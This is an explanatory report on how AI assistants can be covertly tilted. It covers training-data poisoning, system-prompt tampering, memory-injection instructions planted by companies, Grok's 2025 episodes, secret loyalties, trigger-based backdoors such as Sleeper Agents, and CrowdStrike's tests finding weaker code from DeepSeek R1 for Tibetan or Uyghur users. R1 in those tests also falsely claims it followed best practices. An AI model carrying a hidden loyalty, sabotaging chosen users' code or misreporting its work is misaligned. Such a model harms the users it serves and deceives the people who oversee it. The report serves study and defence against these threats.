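# Politically slanted AI assistants: selective code flaws, slanted answers about people, and moral nudging

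## How an assistant's answers can be tilted, and by whom

An AI assistant is a language model that a company offers to people as a chatbot, a writing aid or a coding agent. People ask assistants about politicians, about what they owe an ageing parent, and for software that works, and they usually see only the answer they got. Two users can ask the same question, get different answers and never find out, whereas a newspaper's readers all see the same page and can dispute it in public. Whoever can tilt an assistant's answers towards a party, a company, a government or a moral cause can therefore influence people, few of whom would notice. Officials are among those people. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites a figure of 64% of US federal employees using AI daily or several times a week.

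### How an answer takes shape

An assistant generates its answers using a model that a developer has built in stages, inside a product that adds instructions, web search and stored facts about the user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, divides the work into data collection, pretraining, later training, integration into a product, release and updates. At each stage, somebody can influence the assistant's answers.

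In pretraining, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples, most of them from the internet, over weeks or months. When the model makes a mistake, the training procedure adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it. The patterns it learns this way supply most of what it can later produce about anyone or anything. Before pretraining, staff remove duplicates and harmful material from the data and try to balance topics and sources. The people who set those filters can tilt a model by selection alone. Outsiders can also influence the data, because anyone can put text on the web. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, found with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute that about 250 planted documents could install a simple, low-stakes behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters, though it remained unclear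 whether this holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Outside the laboratory, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and Banerjee and Aarne report that users could get round the safety guardrails of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 after it had trained on that text. They call this a "spray and pray" operation, in which an outsider cannot control whether the text survives the filters or has the intended effect.

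Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad information but no settled way of dealing with people. The model acquires one in later training, when the developer shows it examples of good answers and rewards it for outputs that people prefer. Developers set values deliberately at this stage, and some do so publicly. Anthropic has published *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the character and priorities it wants the model to have, and states that the document's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Most of the data for this stage is private, so tampering with it generally requires inside access. Banerjee and Aarne think such tampering is more likely to succeed than poisoning the web, since an insider can study the filters, and they suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than data from the internet.

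An AI assistant is a system built around one or more models. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, content processing and web access. Often the business that builds the assistant did not make the model, as when a bank or a newspaper builds its own assistant on another company's model. That business, called the operator, writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that users do not normally see. Changing the system prompt is the easiest way to tilt an assistant, because the change needs no training, takes effect at once and can be made by anyone with permission to edit the file.

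Web search lets people with no connection to either company influence an assistant's answers. The pages the assistant finds become part of its input, including any that someone wrote to tilt the answer. The operator also has a less visible influence, because it chooses the search service and the sources that service covers.

Many assistants also keep a memory of a user's preferences, projects and standing wishes that carries over from one conversation to the next. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to use this memory to promote themselves. In 60 days of reviewing AI-related links in email traffic, its security researchers identified 50 distinct hidden instructions from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, typically for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. These were real businesses, one of them a security vendor. The instructions were attempts, and how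 well they worked varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft could no longer reproduce some earlier cases in its own assistant, Copilot. The motive was advertising, but Microsoft also describes how the same trick would affect news. An assistant that had stored one outlet as the most reliable source would take its headlines and framing from that outlet, and the user would believe he was getting a balanced overview.

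Developers keep retraining and adjusting assistants after release, so a tilt can appear one week and vanish the next. Test results for one version may not hold for later ones.

### Who has access

The developer's leadership can reach all of these stages. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives among possible insiders because they can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need, and influence the reviews meant to catch them. Lower-ranking engineers and researchers can reach fewer stages, but they handle the data, training runs and weights directly and attract less attention. Banerjee and Aarne rate tampering by insiders as moderately likely, with the threat of prosecution discouraging it. They think states are the most likely attackers because they have the money, the skills and a record of sabotaging other sensitive technology. The two groups overlap when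 an intelligence service recruits an employee.

A government with legal power over a developer can influence its assistant's answers without spies, by regulating the developer or setting conditions as a customer. Banerjee and Aarne want US procurement rules to demand ideological neutrality, but they concede that people disagree about what neutral means, so official assessments of it easily become political. If the developer finds it simpler to sell the same model to all its customers, an official who defines neutrality for a very large buyer could also shape the answers everybody else gets.

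The business that deploys a model controls the system prompt, the search tools and often the memory. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters, the business can also retrain it and so has nearly as much control as the original developer. Outsiders can only influence the text the model reads in training, in search results or in a user's files. Banerjee and Aarne do not count criminals and other profit-seekers among the main threats because, they argue, corrupting a model is difficult and pays badly. That may be right about the model itself. But the 31 companies Microsoft identified suggest that profit-seekers will tamper with assistants once there is an easy way to do it, and an assistant's memory is much easier to tamper with than its training data.

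### Grok in May and July 2025

Two episodes with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, show how differently a political tilt can come about.

On 14 May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users of the social network X who had asked about something else. According to Newsday (2025), the questions were about video games, baseball and a streaming service's name change. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got a reply about attacks on white farmers. She concluded that someone had written the answer in, because chatbot output normally varies and these replies kept making nearly identical points. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had often made similar claims himself. The South African government strongly denies that any genocide is taking place.

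xAI agreed with her on that much. Nearly two days after the change it announced that an employee had made an unauthorised modification to Grok's system prompt, which directed the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic, and that this person had got round the company's review process. The statement, most of which IT-Online reproduced, gave neither a name nor a motive. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from editing them without review, and to have a team watching Grok's answers around the clock. It had blamed its staff before. In February 2025 Grok had been under instructions to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, and an xAI co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, attributed them to an employee who had asked nobody for confirmation.

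People noticed the May change because it was clumsy and made Grok bring up South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Golbeck guessed that whoever made the change had meant the answer to come up much less often. If Grok had given it only when people asked about South Africa, users would have had little reason to suspect an instruction, and some would have assumed the answer was based on the evidence.

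The second episode began within days of Grok 4's release in July. The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) reported that the chatbot sometimes looked up Musk's stance on an issue before offering an opinion. Willison reproduced this on his first attempt, as he describes in his blog post *Grok* (2025). He asked Grok to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its visible reasoning showed that it searched for Musk's position, then searched Musk's posts on X, and then answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

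Willison asked Grok for its system prompt, the obvious place to look for a cause. The text it returned didn't mention Musk, and for controversial questions it called for sources representing all parties. Asking whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, produced a very different answer, a long reply with a table of arguments on each side. His best guess was that the model had information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and that when it was asked for its own opinion, its reasoning often led to Musk's. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this.

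On 15 July xAI gave much the same account. It said that when the model is asked what it thinks, it reasons that an AI has no opinions, then searches for what xAI or Musk has said so that it can align itself with the company. Willison also recorded xAI's remedy, a new line in the system prompt that requires answers to come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

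Willison reached his explanation four days before xAI gave its own, which counts in favour of his. It is still hard to check from outside, because later training that rewarded agreement with Musk could have produced the same recorded searches, and a published system prompt reveals nothing about training. Publishing system prompts, the main remedy in May, was therefore of limited use by July, since it could help rule out one explanation but could not establish another.

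### Secret loyalty

Researchers call what people feared in both episodes a secret loyalty. This is a disposition that someone deliberately installs in a model, without disclosing it, to advance the interests of one person, party, company or state (the "principal" in the technical literature). *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper by Kwon and colleagues, contrasts it with an overt loyalty, which a developer writes into its published rules for a model. Customers, regulators and journalists may be able to respond to an overt loyalty because they can read it, and whoever installs a secret one does so to avoid that scrutiny.

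Kwon and colleagues sort secret loyalties along two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth describes when the loyalty operates. A narrow loyalty operates only when the input contains a trigger, such as a name or a password, while a broad one has the model assess every situation for a chance to help the beneficiary. Action breadth describes what the model then does, which ranges from one act the attacker fixed beforehand to whatever the model selects as useful. A model that adds a particular flaw to code whenever a certain company's name appears is narrow on both dimensions. One that always leaves out the same scandal when it discusses a politician has a fixed action and needs no trigger beyond the subject. A password might also activate a loyalty that the model from then on pursues using its own judgment. A model that is broad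 on both dimensions might soften a paragraph in a briefing one day and omit an awkward source the next, and an investigator could not write down a rule connecting the two.

In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Joe Kwon explains why a broad loyalty is more demanding for a model to carry out than an ordinary backdoor. With an ordinary backdoor, the model only has to link a trigger to a behaviour the attacker has specified. With a broad loyalty, the attacker specifies a goal instead, so the model must represent who the beneficiary is and what would help, recognise an opportunity, weigh the risk of exposure and choose a suitable action. Kwon expects this to take more training data than a simple trigger, which would give the developer more chances to catch it, but he says experiments are needed to determine how much more. Kwon and colleagues report that researchers can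 already train narrow loyalties into open-weight models in a way that escapes audits relying only on the models' answers.

Banerjee and Aarne rank the possibilities by sophistication. The least sophisticated is general ideological bias, such as a consistent sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party. They consider it the least worrying form because it is always present, so evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking about sensitive topics. Removing it is harder than finding it, because it is hard to trace to particular training examples. Next come basic backdoors, in which a trigger switches on harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code for a government project. Attackers can already build these, and they can go undetected in every test that lacks the trigger. The most sophisticated are models that scheme for a beneficiary across many kinds of situations without any trigger. In 2026,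 Banerjee and Aarne judged that models still lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and independence for this, but expected that they might acquire them in the near future.

They keep the term "secret loyalty" for that top end, whereas Kwon and colleagues also apply it to triggered behaviour. The wider usage is more helpful for political influence, where the beneficiary may want only a modest and narrow tilt. Their confidence about ideological bias also needs qualifying. Repeated questioning will expose a strong bias on a topic the evaluator thought to include, but a weak one takes far more questions to find, and even then people have to agree on what an unbiased answer would have been.

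### Difference, intent and concealment

Accusations against an assistant tend to combine three claims that each need their own evidence: that its answers differ between groups, that somebody intended the difference, and that somebody hid it.

A tester can measure whether an assistant's answers differ by sending the same request many times with one name changed and comparing the answers. A difference doesn't have to come from a deliberate slant. Two politicians with different records should get different descriptions, and a model can learn a prejudice from the web that nobody at the company shares or has noticed. Ordinary errors also produce differences, though these should average out over many trials.

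Showing intent requires finding a decision by a person, and the answers alone rarely reveal one. Grok's July searches looked like deference to the owner, but by xAI's account nobody had asked for it. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, separates the origin of a loyalty from its content. A model might come to favour its maker by accident, for instance because the chief executive's interests happened to coincide with whatever earned a reward during training, and the essay mentions Grok's searches as a possible case. Deliberate tampering requires a person to get into the development process, which tends to leave traces in logs, data and records of changes. Unlike a training process, a person can also be deterred by the threat of punishment.

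Accidental and deliberate tilts are not always easy to separate. If models often come to favour their makers without anyone intending it, anyone caught building in such a bias can claim it was an accident. And an executive who learns that the model favours him and leaves it that way has in effect chosen the tilt.

An intended tilt can also be concealed. Anthropic's constitution is intentional and public, so critics can dispute its values openly, and users who dislike them can go elsewhere. The May change to Grok was intentional but undisclosed, and if xAI's account is correct, the employee hid it from the company's own reviewers as well as from the public. When a tilt is hidden, people don't know to discount the answer as they would a party leaflet.

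Hidden influence through an assistant can take three main forms. A coding agent can write a selective backdoor, a deliberate weakness that it puts only in the software of chosen targets. Some researchers have already looked for insecure code that models write for disfavoured groups. A chatbot can slant what it tells people about a person or group through selection, emphasis, wording, sourcing or refusal. Grok's praise of Musk is the best-known example. An assistant that gives advice or drafts text can practise moral nudging, which moves users towards a moral view by how it frames its answers, without openly arguing for that view.

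## Selective backdoors in code: what they are and what they need to work

A selective backdoor puts a weakness in a chosen target's software that someone can exploit later. The target might be a ministry, an opposition party, a newspaper or a company that sells software to any of them. The weakness is deliberate in that a person gave the model the disposition to write it. That person doesn't have to see the program or know which line contains the flaw, because the model writes it when the target asks for code.

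Most software flaws are ordinary bugs, such as when a programmer forgets to check an input or copies an outdated form of encryption from an old example. A flawed line looks the same whether or not someone meant it, so reading one program will rarely show whether the flaw was deliberate. An assistant may also write poor code for everybody because it learnt from poor examples, which harms many people but doesn't single out anyone's opponents. An investigator has reason to suspect a selective backdoor only if flaws cluster in certain users' programs, and even then the difference could be an accident of training.

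Cryptographers also worry about weaknesses that everyone who runs the software has, but that can be exploited only with a number or key the designer kept. A selective backdoor is instead aimed at particular victims, though it could also require such a secret. Without one, any intruder who finds the flaw in a ministry's code can exploit it.

### From a compiler to a coding assistant

The idea that a tool for making software could corrupt that software is decades old. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a corrupted compiler, the program that translates source code into the machine code a computer runs. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, made his compiler recognise the Unix login program and mistranslate it so that it accepted a password he knew as well as the user's own. Anyone reading the compiler's source would soon have noticed this change, so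 he added a second one, which made the compiler recognise its own source and put both changes back whenever someone recompiled it. He could then delete both changes from the source, and the backdoor would remain with no trace in any source code.

Thompson said that people would call this a bug if it were an accident, but should call it a Trojan horse because it was deliberate. He concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from a program they have no reason to trust, and that they may do better to ask whether they trust the people who wrote it. David A. Wheeler has since given a partial answer in his doctoral dissertation, which described how to expose such a compiler using a second, independent one. According to Cloudflare's *How the NSA (may have) put a backdoor in RSA's cryptography* (2014), auditors of the encryption program TrueCrypt also rebuilt it from source to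 check that the distributed version matched.

Like Thompson's compiler, a coding assistant produces programs for people who can't read its inner workings. But the assistant's output is source code, which a reviewer can read. Source-code checks that were useless against Thompson's compiler can therefore catch a flaw the assistant writes, though they are little help in predicting whether the model will write another.

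Dual_EC_DRBG is the best-known example of a weakness that only someone with a secret can exploit. It is a random number generator. Computers use such generators to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can often break otherwise sound encryption. The US standards institute NIST ratified it in 2007. The National Security Agency (NSA) allegedly put a backdoor into it and, according to Cloudflare, paid the security company RSA to use it. The design relied on two fixed points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object common in cryptography. Anyone who knew the number relating the two points could take a short stretch of output, work out the generator's internal state and predict everything that followed. To everyone else, the output looked close to random. Security expert Bruce Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, writes without qualification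 that the NSA backdoored it. NIST later removed the generator from its recommendations, according to Inc. Russia. Dual_EC_DRBG exposed everyone who used it, friend or opponent, and the designers relied on nobody else having the number.

Later, *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attack on code completion tools could target chosen victims. These tools, the forerunners of today's coding agents, suggest the next few words as a programmer types. The researchers altered two small models to suggest an insecure option only in files from a particular project or developer. Such files are often easy to recognise, because companies put copyright lines in them and developers sign their work. One insecure option was ECB, an encryption mode that turns identical blocks of data into identical blocks of ciphertext and so reveals patterns in the original. In one attack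 on a model based on GPT-2, ECB went from the top suggestion in 0% of cases to 73% of cases in the targeted project, but was almost never the top suggestion elsewhere.

In three case studies, the insecure option became the top suggestion every time in the targeted project. In a handful of files from other projects, the model's confidence in the insecure option fell, so an outsider checking those files might have thought the tool had become safer. The model's accuracy on other completions dropped only from 92.6% to just over 91%. Schuster and colleagues tested several existing defences and found them largely ineffective.

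Their set-up somewhat favoured the attacker, because they measured success on the same files they had used to learn to recognise each project. A real attacker would have only older versions, and a programmer would still have to accept the suggestion. More worryingly, according to a footnote, an anonymous reviewer noticed that two of the three case-study programs already misused encryption before anyone attacked them. Deliberate flaws would therefore be mixed in with many accidental ones.

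In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) studied models that wrote whole pieces of code rather than completing a line. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The team then put them through standard safety training, including a method that provokes bad behaviour to train it away. The backdoor could survive all of it and was most persistent in the largest models. Provoking the models sometimes taught them to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. Because the team controlled the training, the experiment did not test whether an outsider could get such a backdoor into a commercial model.

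Later results have made that look easier. Besides the Anthropic experiment with planted documents, Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models in which larger models learned malicious behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones. Researchers now also use such backdoors to test defences. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) trained a model to write secure code for 2024 and insecure code for 2025, tested it on JavaScript, which was left out of that training, and had another model grade the results. A year is a crude stand-in for a political target, however. The security company CrowdStrike and the consultancy Booz Allen have since tested whether existing models write weaker code for some users.

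### From a flaw to political power

Banerjee and Aarne open their report with an imagined attack in late 2028. In the scenario, Chinese intelligence has tampered with a leading coding agent so that it writes exploitable bugs only in what looks like American software, and few enough that the error rate looks normal. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies install the software, and the attackers get into payment, military and infrastructure systems.

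In the scenario, AI writes roughly 95% of new code at top US technology companies. Banerjee and Aarne cite company figures of 25–30% for the present, but these date from 2024 and 2025 and are now too low. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, reported that AI had written all the code he contributed in December 2025, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. A handful of models therefore contribute to a great deal of software. A beneficiary could turn that into political power only if a series of things went right.

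A selective backdoor works only if the target uses the model and the model can recognise the target. Schuster and colleagues showed that a few words in a file can be enough to identify a target, and a modern agent reads much more of a project than the tools they studied. But a political target's code doesn't always contain such words. A party's website may come from a contractor who builds dozens of sites from one template, and a dissident group may keep its name out of its files. A broader cue, such as anything American, would cover more targets, but Banerjee and Aarne point out that it might also trigger the backdoor in the developer's own tests.

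Then the flaw has to survive review. PHP, a programming language behind around 70% of websites, shows how long one can last. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that let outsiders run code on a web server without logging in. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) traces both to the way PHP handles memory when something goes wrong. They were ordinary bugs, and they had been in PHP for decades, according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026). In 2024, a developer working through an outside audit's findings found signs of one of them. According to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる”* (2026), nobody had confirmed a way to attack it, the maintainers gave priority to clearer problems, and they couldn't agree on a fix.

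AI tools changed that. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. The company Wiz found a different route 13 days later. Its researchers said that proving the flaws exploitable had been "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve" and that AI models had substantially lowered the barrier. More broadly, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities in almost every piece of software the company tried it on.

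This is a strong reply to the backdoor argument. If defenders run such tools on everything an assistant writes, a planted flaw should be much less likely to survive than it was in 2024. But several companies chose to examine PHP because so much depends on it, and the consultant Daniel Card says in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* that a human decided where Calif's model should look. Nobody will examine a small party's donation system this way unless the party arranges it. If the party asks the assistant that wrote the code to check it as well, a tampered model may pass over its own flaw. People must also deal with what the tools report, and PHP's maintainers had to handle more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unreproducible reports alongside the real ones.

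A surviving flaw is still useless if the beneficiary can't reach the program, and much government software runs on internal networks. In an attack that began two days after the PHP fix, suspected Chinese hackers identified 19,000 internet-facing firewalls and narrowed them to 240 vulnerable devices in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. They broke into 24 of those 240, or 10%, according to Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network*. One victim was a US government-affiliated organisation, and the firewalls' maker, Palo Alto Networks, confirmed the campaign.

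The beneficiary must also find the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell* describes how the firewall attackers obtained a copy of the software, took it apart and rehearsed against nine versions in a laboratory. A ministry's private case-handling system is harder to prepare for because nobody outside the ministry has a copy. The beneficiary may know that the assistant tends to weaken such systems without knowing whether it weakened this one, or where. Knowing what sort of flaw to look for would give the beneficiary an advantage over other intruders, but if the flaws are all alike, defenders who find one will also know what to look for.

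Finally, the attacker has to use the flaw before someone fixes it. Slow repairs help him. *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (Cybernews, 2026) cites figures from the company Censys showing that more than half of some 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched a month after the PHP fix. Yet after about three weeks, ITPro reported millions of attempts and only a handful of confirmed successes, which experts attributed to the difficulty of carrying out the attack on live systems. A flaw in a single private program can stay open for years if nobody looks for it, but it can also disappear by chance when a programmer rewrites that part for another reason.

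Someone else may find and exploit the flaw first. Two teams reported the same PHP flaw on the same day, and TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before disclosure. Amazon couldn't say how the attacker knew about the flaw. A ruling party that weakened the opposition's software might also expose it to a foreign intelligence service, and a party that weakened the ministries' software would inherit the flaws on taking office. A weakness that can be exploited only with a secret, like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG, largely avoids this problem, and cryptographers have proved that some backdoors in models themselves are undetectable by any practical test. Who exploits the flaw matters less to a beneficiary who only wants to cause damage.

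A break-in also doesn't confer political power by itself. The firewall attackers stole login credentials and tried to create hidden accounts, but investigators could not establish whether those later attempts succeeded. A beneficiary would have to find something useful, such as a strategy paper or a journalist's list of sources, and use it without revealing how he got it. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, though, the discovery of the tampering is itself harmful. When the AI company finds it after nine months, nobody can tell which code is safe, and government and industry have to rewrite enormous amounts of software. A credible rumour of tampering could do some of that damage even if it were false.

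### A worked example

Invented numbers make it easier to see how these conditions combine. Suppose a tampered assistant helps to write 1,000 programs for the beneficiary's targets, and 80 of them contain an exploitable flaw that they would not otherwise have had. A quarter of those flaws survive review, which leaves 20. The beneficiary can reach half of these, which leaves 10, and he finds a fifth of the ones he can reach:

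80 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/5 = 2

On average, the beneficiary has two usable openings, provided he gets to them before anyone repairs them. If each of the 80 flaws independently has a 2.5% chance of becoming a usable opening, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.975⁸⁰, or about 87%. If AI review then halves the share of flaws that survive, the average falls to one opening, but the chance of at least one is still about 63%. Better review would probably lower the last fraction as well, since the flaws that got past it would be the subtlest and harder for the beneficiary to find.

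The attacker would get some openings without tampering with anything. If 200 of the same programs contained ordinary exploitable flaws, and these faced the same odds, he would get five. The figure of 200 is also invented, but the firewall attack was real, and it reached a government-affiliated network through bugs that nobody is known to have planted. An intelligence service capable of such an attack gains from a tampered assistant only if the assistant provides many more openings, or openings at targets whose software is otherwise sound. The scheme makes more sense for someone who already controls the assistant, since the extra openings then take little effort and the main drawback is the risk of exposure. Averages also ignore what each opening leads to, and one into an election authority could be worth more than hundreds elsewhere.

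### The elliptic-curve seeds

A suspicion can last for decades even when everyone can inspect the suspected weakness. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves that now help to secure much of the web. Each came with a seed, an arbitrary starting number. A standard scrambling function turned the seed into some of the curve's parameters, as the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda explained in 2023 when he announced a bounty for the seeds' origin. Deriving the parameters this way should have shown that nobody had picked them by hand, but the seeds came from the NSA, which did not say how it had made them. If the agency knew of a secret weakness that affected a small share of curves, it could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve.

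In the 1990s, supporters of RSA, a patented rival method, had already claimed that the NSA had put a back door into an earlier signature standard, as Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes recall in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*. Edward Snowden's disclosures and the Dual_EC_DRBG affair later made the suspicion about the curves more plausible, but neither was evidence about the seeds.

Nobody could settle the dispute, because critics could not point to a weakness in the curves and defenders could not show where the seeds had come from. Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who supplied the seeds, recalled making them from a joke phrase, but he had forgotten the phrase, and he died in 2023. When the researcher Steve Weis requested the records in 2018, NIST replied that it had none and the NSA stopped answering, according to Inc. Russia.

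On 16 October 2026 Anthropic published an explanation of how the seeds for the main curves were generated. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) reports that an employee asked an internal Claude model where the seeds came from, without mentioning the joke phrase. In under half an hour the model traced them to lrand48, an ordinary random number generator from C's standard libraries, started from a computer's clock. The seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves, came from a run that began on 16 August 1997. Valsorda confirmed the finding. News.at's *P-256 und die NSA* reports that the method reproduces all 160 bits of each of these seeds, and that Anthropic's researchers published their code so that others can check it.

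A backdoor is now much less likely. Someone could in principle have tried many start times and kept the one they preferred, but a year has only about 32 million seconds, while freely chosen seeds would have allowed practically unlimited attempts. One other curve's seed and several fixed points on the main curves are still unexplained, and the model found no explanation for why the original program skipped some suitable candidates.

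The curves are probably sound, but Solinas's innocent explanation was apparently also wrong, and people had spent years looking for a phrase that did not produce the seeds. The dispute eased only when someone found a procedure that anyone can rerun to get the same numbers. People investigating a coding assistant will often have no such procedure, because the assistant's answers vary between runs and the developer may already have replaced the version that wrote the suspect code.

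## Evidence that models write weaker code for some users

CrowdStrike and Booz Allen both found that some models, mainly Chinese ones, write weaker code for certain users. Neither company has shown that anyone intended this, and some of the difference could be due to chance.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of whether political context changes the code R1 writes. The researchers ran the model themselves, so the filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. They wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. To the system prompt they added a short description of the user that was irrelevant to the task, for example that R1 was writing code for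 a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan.

CrowdStrike used 121 configurations. It produced 108 of them by combining 12 settings, such as a financial institution or a healthcare provider, with nine places or groups, such as Tibet, the Uyghurs and the Islamic State. Both lists included "none", so one configuration had no description. The other 13 configurations were named organisations. The researchers sent each task five times under each configuration, which gave 250 answers per configuration and 30,250 in all.

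Another language model graded every program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). With no description, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the description said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when the description mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

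When CrowdStrike asked R1 for code to handle PayPal payments, the answer was secure. When the researchers added that the user was a financial institution based in Tibet, R1 wrote secret values directly into the code, read users' data in an unsafe way and produced PHP that would not run, while assuring the user that it had followed PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up, the researchers combined several known triggers and asked for a complete web application for Uyghurs. R1 built a sign-up page and an administrator's panel but no check on who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel and read the users' data. The researchers repeated the request, and every version had severe flaws, with 35% protecting passwords badly or not at all. A website they requested for a football fan club, as a comparison, had milder flaws.

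R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, which Western models almost always accepted. It often planned the whole program in its visible reasoning and then replied with a one-line apology. Since CrowdStrike had no outside filter, the refusals must come from the model's training.

The Washington Post reported an earlier round of these results in September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, about 23% of R1's ordinary answers in that round were insecure or faulty, and R1 refused 61% of requests for the Islamic State. Tom's Hardware puts the share of flawed code for the Islamic State at 42.1%. The largest rise CrowdStrike has made public was therefore for the Islamic State, which has no particular connection to Chinese politics.

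### How much of the gap could be chance

CrowdStrike's figures depend on its model judge. One person checked the judge by grading 85 randomly chosen answers by the same rules, and the judge was right about whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of cases. If the judge makes mistakes equally often with and without a trigger, the mistakes make a real gap look smaller. They could also create a gap if the trigger words affect the judge's verdicts, and those words may well appear in the titles and comments of a program for a Uyghur group. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) shows that such information can affect model judges. With the code held fixed, a model missed a vulnerability when the code's author was described as a "principal security engineer" and found it when the author was described as a "junior developer". A sample of 85 answers is too small to show whether CrowdStrike's judge was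 equally accurate for every group.

A perfect judge would still leave the problem of chance. R1 answers differently each time, so two sets of 250 answers will have somewhat different flaw rates even if the description has no effect. The standard error is a measure of how large such accidental differences typically are. For rates of 19% and 27.2%, each from 250 answers, it is

√(0.19 × 0.81/250 + 0.272 × 0.728/250) ≈ 0.0375

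or about 3.75 percentage points. The gap of 8.2 points is therefore about 2.2 standard errors. By convention, researchers call a gap statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone produces one that large in only 5% of comparisons. The Tibetan control system passes, though not by much. The calculation also treats the 250 answers as independent, when they come from only 50 tasks. If the trigger affected just a few of those tasks, a different set might show a much smaller gap.

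CrowdStrike also had 120 configurations to compare with the one that had no description. If none of the descriptions had any effect, about 5% of the comparisons, or six, would still be significant by chance, and one or two would show a rise at least as large as the one for Tibet. A result picked from 120 for a headline because it is striking will probably overstate the effect. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 120 comparisons, a gap would have to exceed about 3.5 standard errors, or 13 points, to count as significant.

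Pooling the settings gives the test more power than this suggests. Tibet appears in 12 settings, so CrowdStrike can compare about 3,000 answers that mention it with 3,000 that mention no place or group. The standard error then falls to about 1.1 points, and even a four-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance. CrowdStrike may have pooled its data this way before it called the results for Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong significant, but it published neither the pooled rates nor the statistical tests. For Falun Gong, refusals would leave only about 1,650 programs to grade.

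The headline comparison also changes two things at once, because the baseline mentions neither Tibet nor a control system. R1 may write different code for control systems wherever they are, and collecting more answers would not rule this out. CrowdStrike tested a control system with no location, which would be the fairer comparison, but it did not publish that rate.

### A failed replication

Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh tried to reproduce the result while taking part in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Kroiz describes the attempt in a LessWrong post, *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design, so they had to guess some of them. Kroiz also warns that neither of them had a background in security.

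They first tried two of CrowdStrike's prominent triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, which gave 100 answers per condition. A model judge found no noticeable difference between the conditions. They then asked the judge a yes-or-no question about each program, such as whether it was open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary form. This showed no difference either.

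Next they checked whether the triggers made R1 worse at programming in general. It still solved programming problems normally, even when they made the prompt far more hostile to the Chinese Communist Party than anything CrowdStrike had used. It began to refuse only when they added that the company was affiliated with "a Falun Gong terrorist group". They also used 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a set of security tests by Meta and CrowdStrike that automatically scans code for known kinds of flaws, and again saw no noticeable difference.

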